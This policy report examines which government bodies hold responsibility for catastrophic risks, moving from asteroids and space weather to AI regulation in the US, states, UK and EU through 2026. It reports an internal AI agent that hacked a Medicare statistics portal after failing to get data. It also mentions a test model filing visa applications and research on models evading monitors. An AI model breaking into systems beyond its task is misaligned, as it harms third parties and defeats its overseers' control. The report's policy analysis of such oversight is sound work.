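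Congress then put part of this arrangement into law with the *PROSWIFT Act* (2020), enacted on October 21. The American Institute of Physics' *PROSWIFT Act* lists six departments and agencies that share research, forecasting, preparedness and response under the act, with OSTP and the National Science and Technology Council coordinating them. The Council had 90 days to set up a working group, according to an excerpt in the National Academies' *Public Law 116-181*. One of the act's findings, included in Counsel Stack's *51 U.S.C. § 60601*, concerns "clear roles and accountability" for federal departments, so its drafters had the problem of ownership in mind.

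Two senators and two representatives, one from each party in each chamber, championed the space weather bill, SpaceNews reported. It took five years to pass. The House science committee reached agreement after adding a pilot program for commercial space weather data, which Frank Lucas, the committee's senior Republican, had proposed. The Senate then passed the bill by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Five Years in the Making, Space Weather Bill Finally Clears Congress*. The final version gave industry something to gain and imposed no large new costs on power companies.

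In his signing statement, Trump (2020) objected that the act did nothing to help critical infrastructure withstand a storm, however accurate the forecasts became. The criticism was fair, but Congress had addressed the subject elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Space Weather* notes that the defense authorization law for fiscal 2020 included provisions on infrastructure resilience and emergency response, which paralleled an executive order on electromagnetic pulses.

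The result is divided ownership with a coordinator, which falls short of having a single owner. Still, the government assigned the roles without pressure from a recent catastrophe. The Quebec blackout fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but it happened 26 years before the strategy, and he was writing about attention that rises soon after an event.

As with asteroids and volcanoes, Congress assigned the work of observing and warning more clearly than the work of protecting people. Observation is relatively cheap and scientists are eager to do it, while protection costs more and often requires companies or other departments to change what they do.

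### One law for every catastrophe

In June 2022, Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat who had also championed the space weather bill, introduced a single bill covering all such risks. The first version, in the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), would have required the president to set up an interagency committee within 90 days, led by a senior representative of the president and a deputy administrator of FEMA. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) describes the amended version that Peters's committee approved in August.

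Congress passed a weaker version in December as part of the annual defense authorization law. The definitions and duties are now in the U.S. Code.

| | Bill as introduced | Senate committee's version | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The president, with an interagency committee | The same | The secretary of homeland security, with FEMA's administrator |
| Risk assessment | Once, within a year | Within a year, then every ten years | Within a year, then every ten years |
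| Report on whether the government could keep functioning | Required | Required | Not required |
| Strategy for protecting civilians | Due within a year | An annex to existing federal plans | An annex, with no deadline |

Moving the duty from the president to a cabinet secretary probably mattered most. Homeland Security can't give orders to the departments of Defense, Energy or Health and Human Services, and the law gives its secretary no new authority except to coordinate the required assessments and reports. The health secretary had a similar problem with the 2018 biodefense strategy. A committee led partly by the president's representative could have taken disputes to the president more easily, although such committees often achieve little when the president is busy.

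Only the assessment has a fixed due date. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of adding the annex, which has no deadline, and Homeland Security must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. If the department never writes the annex, neither one-year period begins.

The Senate bill would not have created an owner either, because its committee would have had no program of its own for reducing any risk. The Congressional Budget Office did not estimate what the bill would cost to carry out. A law that gives nobody new money or power is easier to pass, and this one took exactly six months from introduction to signature, compared with five years for the space weather law.

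The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs named the abuse of AI as a potential emerging risk, but the enacted law refers more broadly to threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies."

### What the assessment found

Homeland Security and FEMA asked a research center that RAND runs for the department to do the assessment, which covered six hazards, including AI. The report to Congress was due on December 23, 2023. RAND announced its study on October 31, 2024, about ten months after the deadline, in the newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024).

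RAND concluded that global catastrophic risk as a whole had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the next decade. It expected the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay level or fall, but nuclear war, pandemics and climate change appeared to be getting more dangerous because of human activity. Researchers' estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80 percent. Congress had asked for a cumulative estimate for the next 30 years, but the assessment's summary does not give one, and RAND explains in one chapter why it did not focus on probabilities.

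The estimates for natural hazards are still useful for testing one explanation of ownership, that governments designate owners for the largest risks first. RAND put super-eruptions at about one every 15,000 years, and impacts by objects 3 kilometers wide, which could devastate the whole world, at about one every 10 million:

10,000,000 ÷ 15,000 ≈ 670

A super-eruption is therefore about 670 times as likely. Other estimates of eruption frequency are much lower, but even at one every 714,000 years, an eruption would be 14 times as likely as the impact. If the eruption killed a tenth of humanity and the impact killed everyone, the eruption would still cause more deaths on average, because the impact would be only ten times as deadly. That would make the eruption the greater risk unless one gives extinction extra weight. Yet no office is responsible for the global effects of a super-eruption,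 as one is for the asteroid hazard.

A likelier reason is that astronomers knew how to make progress on asteroids, while RAND found no credible way to prevent a super-eruption.

RAND was much less certain about AI. It found that AI could amplify the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, destabilize governments and economies, and possibly leave people without control over their future. It called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and found little empirical evidence or rigorous modeling for estimating it. The possible measures it lists include building safer systems, pausing development until safety protocols exist, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, monitoring systems in use, and being able to withdraw or reverse them.

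However, RAND wrote "not applicable" for response and recovery after an AI catastrophe, because nobody knew enough about how one might unfold. The 2022 law is therefore an awkward fit for AI, since the main practical work it requires is planning a response. The planning could still help if AI contributed to a more familiar disaster, such as a long power failure, because the law requires planners to assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed.

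RAND recommended that countries include these assessments in their risk management, fund a coordinated research program, and cooperate more closely. It advised writing detailed plans where the evidence is good enough, and otherwise adapting strategies to uncertainty that research can't remove. This is sensible advice for a poorly understood risk, but RAND addressed it to "the United States and other countries", not to a particular agency.

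Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, called the assessment an excellent starting point. He read its treatment of climate change as showing severe local and regional harm but no existential risk, and argued that the greatest dangers may lie where people are not looking. One of the better arguments for a law that covers every catastrophe is that it would assign someone to keep looking for such dangers.

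### After the assessment

Homeland Security and FEMA do not appear to have published the annex or reported the exercise that should follow it. The Senate committee's version would have required them to make the annex public, but the U.S. Code does not, so they may have done work that outsiders can't see.

FEMA's other decisions suggest that the work is not a priority. The annex is supposed to promote personal and local readiness, yet in September 2025 the agency closed its Individual and Community Preparedness Division, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's FEMA Abandons Programs to Prepare Americans for Disaster* (2026). When FEMA (2026) announced Cameron Hamilton as its new administrator, it described its original mission as that of a "lean, deployable disaster force" that supports states and local leaders. Gardner's *A Redefinition of "Emergency Management" Could Upend FEMA's Mission*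 (2026) reports that in late September 2026 Hamilton redefined emergency management as the "strategic coordination of emergency services".

None of this repeals the 2022 law. An agency that sees its core task as coordinating emergency services may treat a study of human extinction as a distraction, as James Q. Wilson's theory would predict. But the law requires FEMA to assume a catastrophe that overwhelms all the states at once, and states are poorly placed to plan for one. That is true even if, as FEMA could argue, states should lead on ordinary disasters and a smaller agency would respond faster.

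Research has continued outside the government. RAND asked the public about the same hazards in *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards*. In early 2025, it also questioned 24 American AI experts, in three rounds, about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The experts grew more skeptical as the rounds went on, and *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term.

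The law does not require the government to revise its 2024 assessment of AI before the next assessment is due in December 2033, however much the technology changes.

### What was necessary, and what only helped

Designation does not require a recent disaster, since neither the space weather designation nor the 2010 asteroid letter followed one. Disasters do seem to speed up designation, and they can make up for a shortage of persistent legislators. Without a recent catastrophe, Brown and Rohrabacher needed 15 years to get a survey into law, and the sponsors of the space weather bill needed five. COVID-19 allowed Murray and Burr to establish OPPR much faster.

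Audits and statutory deadlines also seem to have sped up designation in some cases, but they were missing or ineffective in others. Expert reports had more influence on what the designated body would do than on whether one was designated, since NASA based the form of its office on a report it had left unused for five years.

The cause most likely to have been necessary is an existing agency that could do at least part of the job. NASA, the Commerce Department's forecasters and the health agencies were all doing related work before Congress gave them broader or clearer duties. OPPR is a partial exception because Congress created it as a new body, but its staff came mostly from agencies that already worked on disease. No agency was already doing similar work for the worldwide harvest failure after a super-eruption.

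The next factor is a cheap first task that threatens no powerful industry. Every case here had one, but a disaster that frightens the public can probably take its place. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress made drug companies prove that their products worked, although the industry had resisted tougher rules.

These conclusions rest on a handful of cases, and most were included because some kind of designation occurred. Suppose a determined legislator championed each of four risks that got owners, while another 12 risks had champions but never got owners. Champions would have succeeded in only 4 of 16 cases, but studying just the four successes would make them look more effective than they were. Nobody has a complete list of the failures, so the cases can suggest what a risk needs to get an owner but can't show how often those conditions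 are enough.

The cases also influenced one another, so counting them as separate confirmations would exaggerate the evidence. They all come from the US government, Peters sponsored both the space weather law and the law on global catastrophes, and in 2022 every member of Congress had just lived through a pandemic.

Some findings would change these conclusions. NASA's internal records might show that its leaders approved the planetary defense office because of Chelyabinsk and used the audit as a pretext, which would strengthen the case that disasters lead governments to designate owners. The claim that existing skill is necessary would be false if a government had created an owner in a quiet period, with no agency already doing related work. Other countries might offer a better test. The British government, for example, has a general rule of naming a lead department for each major kind of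 emergency. If those departments prepare as seriously for rare emergencies as for common ones, a government may be able to designate effective owners without a disaster or a determined legislator for each risk.

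## Who is responsible for catastrophic risk from AI now

The United States has no equivalent of a British lead department for a catastrophe caused by AI. More than a dozen bodies in the federal government, the states and abroad have some task related to such a catastrophe, and most took it on after 2022.

Two dangers matter most. One is mass-casualty misuse, such as someone using an AI model to help make a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system does things its developers did not intend and they cannot stop or correct it. A body that only tests models, makes companies publish information or protects consumers may help with both dangers without having a duty to reduce either.

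### Tests that companies can decline

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal office that specializes in testing AI models. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI therefore studies mass-casualty misuse, but its role is limited to measuring the danger.

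No act of Congress created CAISI, so a commerce secretary could probably close it. Its staff and money come from NIST. In fiscal 2024, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on it. That is about a quarter of what NASA's planetary defense office expected to have left in 2026 after paying for its telescope.

CAISI also can't compel a company to submit a model. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to give it access, and Google, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to do the same, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The early agreements did not provide for making the results public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

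In June 2026 President Trump gave the central decision to a different agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of how well a model can attack or defend computer systems. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorizes mandatory licensing.

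The order's focus on hacking is understandable, because Anthropic had announced a model called Mythos two months earlier. Insurance Journal reports that it had already found 6,202 serious software vulnerabilities. However, a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall outside the order. So would a model that tended to evade its developers' control, unless it also passed the hacking threshold.

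The Congressional Research Service also noted that a major developer could decline to take part, or that 30 days could be too short to find a problem. The order relies on money that agencies already have. It directs the Treasury Department to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, but the department had not specifically requested funds for one in its 2027 budget.

Outsiders can't easily check the work either. The administration finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no independent expert can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which take no money from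 AI developers, assess the tests while the agencies keep the final decision. This would preserve secrecy, because the centers already do classified work for the Defense Department.

### A power that nobody has to use

Within two weeks of signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration forced two AI models off the market. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers after the government imposed export controls on them for national security reasons (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The Commerce Department issued the controls. A senior official blamed them on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

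The federal government can therefore act against a dangerous model, which meets one of the conditions for ownership, but it has no duty to do so. Export law allows the Commerce Department to restrict a technology that threatens national security. It doesn't require the department to look for dangerous models, and it sets no safety standard that developers could check a model against in advance. It also might not cover a company that trained a dangerous model and used it only inside the United States, with no foreign staff or customers, because the company might not be exporting anything.

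### The White House and its new task force

OSTP and the National Security Council have the same roles in AI as in other subjects, and neither has a specific legal duty to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Under the June order, other agencies consult officials including the president's science and national security advisers.

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced on social media a new body above this arrangement, the "Super Intelligence Force". He named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

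The task force has a prominent leader and access to the president, which the pandemic office lacked after January 2025. But Trump described its purpose as keeping America ahead in the technology and protecting Americans' interests, and did not mention catastrophes. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that he also did not specify its powers or who would oversee it.

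So far it has mainly added dates to a voluntary agreement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed the agreement, called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", in late September. Its four points are built around internal controls and independent audits. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation.

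At a meeting in early December, the companies agreed that by December 31 each would form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

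Still, the task force got these dates from six powerful companies in two months, and Congress has passed nothing comparable. But the dates are promises, so a company that misses one will not have broken the law, and the White House can easily drop the subject.

### Consumer protection and the states

The Federal Trade Commission has its own budget, investigators, lawyers and subpoena power. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer law. Axios reported later that month that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

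The Commission enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A company that advertised safeguards it did not have could violate the ban before anyone was hurt. But the Commission's duty covers catastrophes only when they harm consumers. The law is therefore poorly suited to loss of control, because a system that escapes from a developer's own computers may have no customers.

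California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Such risks include a model giving expert help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of its developer or user.

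California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. They have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. But the law doesn't let either office order a company to hold back a model, and a company can comply by following a weak framework.

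New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. An Illinois law taking effect at the same time will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state. All three states regulate transparency about catastrophic risk, and the Illinois audits will also check whether what companies publish is true.

### Britain, the European Union and the agreements between states

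Britain's AI Security Institute has done some of the most direct government research on loss of control, including tests of whether models can copy themselves or get around the people monitoring them. It also studies how models could help people develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It has had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its legal position resembles CAISI's because ministers created it in 2023 without an act of Parliament, and it relies on companies to let it test their models.

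The European Union's AI Office has both a duty and the power to address catastrophic risk from AI. The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks, and imposes extra obligations on those that pose a "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose one. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act's code of practice lists loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction among the risks to assess.

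Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, that would be

0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

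The Office comes closer to owning the risk than any other body, although its strongest powers are only four months old. Its main limit is geographic, because the Act applies to models that companies place on the European market. It is unclear how far the Act applies to a model that an American company uses only internally, and recalling a model from Europe wouldn't make it safe elsewhere.

The bodies that governments use to coordinate on AI have no power over developers. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, formed a network of AI safety institutes in 2024 to compare testing methods, and in 2025 they dropped "safety" from its name. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue among governments in 2025. The panel summarizes evidence about non-military AI and is not allowed to tell governments what to do.

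After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could help in a crisis, especially if one government might mistake an AI system's cyberattack for a deliberate attack by the other. But it can carry a warning only after someone has noticed an incident and told one of the governments.

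### The agent in the Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, an internal AI agent at OpenAI was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from an Australian government health institute, it hacked into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

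Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | 0 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| August 12 | 54 | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date |
| September 10 | 83 | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public |
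| September 11 | 84 | Services Australia notices the email in a daily check |
| September 15 | 88 | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |
| About September 19 | 92 | The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute have all learned of it |

The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything. OpenAI discovered the breach itself while reviewing billions of test and training runs. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese nevertheless called what happened "fundamentally unacceptable", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), and complained about how long OpenAI had taken to disclose it.

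Services Australia clearly had to repair its own server, but it is much less clear who, if anyone, had a duty to discover or report the breach. Australia's data-breach law concerns personal information, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had obtained any. SB 53 was in force in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, but it probably didn't require a report because it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but here the agent broke into someone else's computer.

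The federal arrangements did not fit the case any better. Executive Order 14409 provides for testing before release, but this agent was internal. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but the main hacking law punishes intentional access, and OpenAI had apparently asked the agent only to do research.

A reporting deadline would have shortened part of the delay. Counted from August 12, a 15-day limit would have expired on August 27 and a 72-hour limit on August 15, two to four weeks before OpenAI sent its email. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, when perhaps nobody at OpenAI knew. That would have required monitoring agents while they ran, and no government body had a duty to ensure that OpenAI did this.

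The Australian government formed a task force, ordered a rapid review and is planning an AI safety law for 2027. The documents show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. Australia had an AI Safety Institute at the time, but OpenAI's email went to an inbox for the public, and the news was passed along for about nine days before it reached the institute.

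### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on the most advanced AI models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
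|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Form | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |
| Responsible body | New Commerce Department regulator | New Commerce Department regulator | Commerce secretary and CAISI |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
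| What the government could block | Dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards | Any advanced model that lacks approval for release | Unacceptably dangerous models, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits |

An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was before the House in July. Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing such models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, co-led that version but is not formally a sponsor of the revision. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

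The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, and the export controls on Anthropic's models support their view. A law would add known rules and a body required to apply them. But it would require approval before release, and OpenAI had not released the agent that entered the Medicare portal.

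The SAFE AI Act would go further in that direction by having evaluators test models before companies use them internally. It would also allow CAISI to require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could effectively ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. Many researchers consider such research a likely route to losing control of AI. Even these tests might have missed the Medicare breach, because the agent may still have been in training. OpenAI's review covered training runs as well as evaluations.

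Developers would also be liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions, so a body like Services Australia could claim its costs, at least if it were in the United States. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost at once, but most other measures would begin 18 months after the bill was signed. If the president signed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028.

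Any of the three would bring the Commerce Department much closer to owning the risk. They would give it a legal duty, an accountable official and the power to block a model. Congress would still have to fund the work through a separate appropriation, which it did not provide when it gave the pandemic office a comparable list of duties.

### Divided ownership, with a gap

The table applies the five conditions to the bodies as they stand in December 2026.

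| Body | Legal duty | Answerable official | Money and staff | Power to act | Outside check | What its task covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None in statute | Its director, under the commerce secretary | A share of NIST's | Can test if companies agree | Inspector general, Congress | Testing, including for misuse |
| NSA, under the June order | Presidential order only | NSA director | Its own, with no new money | Can designate models, but access is voluntary | Congress; no outside validation of the tests | Cyber capabilities |
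| Commerce Department, export controls | A power, with no duty to use it for AI safety | Commerce secretary | Its own | Can restrict models | Congress | National security |
| OSTP and National Security Council | To advise and coordinate | The president's advisers | Small staffs | Can persuade | Limited | No specific duty on AI catastrophes |
| Super Intelligence Force | None | Clayton | None announced | Can persuade | None announced | American leadership in AI, voluntary safeguards |
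| Federal Trade Commission | To enforce consumer law | Its chairman | Its own | Can subpoena and sue | Courts, Congress | Consumer harm |
| California | To receive reports and enforce SB 53 | Attorney general, emergency services director | Its own | Can seek fines | Courts, legislature | Transparency about both dangers |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | To enforce their laws | State officials | Their own | New York can seek fines; Illinois will require audits | Courts, legislatures | Transparency, and audits in Illinois |
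| UK AI Security Institute | None in statute | Its director, under a minister | Its own | Can test if companies agree | Parliament | Testing for both dangers |
| EU AI Office | To enforce the AI Act | The European Commission | Its own | Can restrict, recall and fine | Courts, European Parliament | Both dangers, for models on the EU market |
| Network of AI institutes | None | None | Its members' own | None | None | Methods of testing |
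| UN panel and dialogue | To report and discuss | The chairs | UN support | None | General Assembly | Scientific advice, outside the military |
| US-China dialogue and channel | None | None for the whole | The two governments' own | Can pass on warnings | None | Incidents and discussion |

Responsibility for catastrophic risk from AI is therefore divided. The EU AI Office has a duty to make developers reduce the risk, and American states have laws about it, but it has no owner in Washington, even in name. The Super Intelligence Force comes closest, but Trump did not make it responsible for preventing catastrophes. If an AI system caused one, Clayton, the commerce secretary, the NSA director and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission could each truthfully tell Congress that no law had given them full responsibility for preventing it.

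Responsibility varies by type of risk. Several agencies work on AI-assisted hacking, and CAISI at least tests whether AI models can help with biological and chemical weapons. Within the United States, loss of control inside an American company's own systems is close to being a risk that no agency owns. California asks companies to describe how they manage it, but no federal body has a duty to reduce it.

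AI developers can act on catastrophic risk, but each company answers at most for its own models. A defender of self-regulation could still call developers the owners of the risk, because they have far more money and skill than any regulator and can shut down their own models immediately. Any workable system will depend on them. However, the outside auditors they have promised to hire will work for them, and a developer that thinks a rival is moving too fast can't make it slow down and may decide to move faster itself.

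## Whether AI could get a designated owner, and whether it should

Most of the causes that helped asteroids and pandemics get designated owners are already present for AI. An existing agency that can do part of the job seemed the most necessary of these causes in the earlier cases, but it is the weakest for AI. Unlike asteroids, AI also has a large and profitable industry behind it, and some forecasters expect it to surpass human experts before Congress could get a regulator running.

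### Which causes are present

AI incidents are no longer rare. On September 16, 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders that the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and several whistleblowers' accounts required a strong response. The letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), asked the government to set binding safety standards. A month later the Super Intelligence Force, the president's AI task force, held its first official meeting. Stan (2026) reports that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

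Thomas Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes events that only reveal the possibility of greater harm, so AI incidents such as the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal could qualify. But people disagree about what these incidents reveal, whereas the object that exploded over Chelyabinsk was clearly an asteroid. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026) accepts that AI poses risks but rejects the popular description of AIs as "going rogue". An official who sees the break-in as one company's security failure can leave it to existing laws, while one who sees it as an early loss of control has a reason to want a new agency.

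By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, as Hashim and colleagues note, and most sponsors of the three main bills are Democrats, so they will be able to call hearings and schedule votes. The bills will still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, which means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. When the White House announced its agreement with AI companies in September, the vice president praised the policy of working with them instead of regulating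 them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Experts have proposed designs for a responsible body as well as warning of the risks. The three main bills give Congress the kind of ready-made proposal that John Kingdon thought a policy window requires, and more proposals may follow. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says the task force has asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability." If the advisers recommend a responsible body, their report could do for AI what the 2010 task force did for NASA's planetary defense office.

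Audits have contributed less, because no federal agency is responsible for reducing catastrophic risk from AI. But auditors can also look for gaps in responsibility, as the Government Accountability Office did for biodefense in 2011. A similar review for AI would be cheap, and any congressional committee chair could request one.

The federal government's AI testing office, CAISI, comes closest to having the skill needed, but it is small and depends on companies for access to their models. Britain staffed its much larger AI Security Institute within about two years, so a government can build this skill quickly if it funds the work.

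An owner for AI could also start with a cheap task, early warning. Stan reports that Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, is to build a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. Congress assigned watching and warning before protection for asteroids, volcanoes and space weather, and the same order seems to be emerging for AI.

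### Where the comparison with asteroids breaks down

AI developers could lose a great deal from a strict regulator, whereas no company loses money when the government looks for asteroids. Even developers that support regulation try to shape it. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, one of the three main bills, and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Hashim favors strong regulation. Even so, the draft is a bad sign of what other developers would accept, because Anthropic has long presented itself as the developer most concerned with safety.

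Companies may still want some kind of federal owner, because a single national rulebook could replace many state ones. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The industry's influence could therefore produce an owner in name only, with less power than the states had before.

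Other profitable industries have federal safety regulators, so an industry's opposition can be overcome, though usually only after people have died. In 1938, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people. It created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, two years after a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128. Civilian nuclear power is an exception, because Congress assigned responsibility for its safety before anyone had a commercial reactor to defend. It is too late to do the same for AI, because companies already have commercial AI products to defend.

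Astronomers can also calculate the chance that a known asteroid will hit the Earth, while experts on AI disagree about the size of the danger and even about how to estimate it. This matters less for creating an owner than for deciding what the owner should do. Suppose that a regulator costs $200 million a year and that an AI catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. The regulator is worth its cost if it lowers the annual chance of a catastrophe by

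$200 million ÷ $2 trillion = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

To justify its cost, the regulator would need to remove only a five-hundredth of the risk for someone who puts the annual chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, and a tenth for someone who puts it at 0.1 percent. Both could reasonably vote for it. A halt to AI development that cost $500 billion would have to lower the chance by 25 percentage points, which is more than either person's estimate of the total risk, although both might change their minds if the catastrophe could end civilization. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real gap between cheap and expensive measures.

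A harder problem is that nobody could easily tell whether the regulator was succeeding. NASA can measure its progress against its target of finding 90 percent of large near-Earth asteroids. An AI regulator could count the share of advanced models that outsiders tested before companies deployed them, or the hours between an incident and a report. These numbers are useful, but they measure activity rather than how much the risk has fallen. James Q. Wilson described the same problem in a peacetime army, whose training can be observed but whose performance in war cannot.

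AI's danger also comes from a product that people want. An asteroid survey costs money and little else, whereas delaying a model could delay a medical discovery. Economists have long argued that drug regulators are too cautious because the public sees the patients harmed by an approved drug but not those who would have benefited from a delayed one. An AI regulator would be tempted to be too cautious for the same reason, but developers would know which products it was holding up and could complain at once to the White House. These pressures could make the regulator too strict or too lenient, so Congress would need to tell it how to weigh benefits against risks.

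Most AI expertise is inside the companies, and a regulator can rely on it only up to a point. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators later found that important facts about the plane's flight-control software had not reached the officials who needed them. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This would give the evaluators better access without letting the company evaluate its own work, though they would still depend on the company for much of their information.

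AI has a large advantage over asteroids in the attention it gets. People laughed at the asteroid threat in the early 1990s, but AI companies' chief executives have signed an accord with the president. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down, and a poll published in Transformer found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

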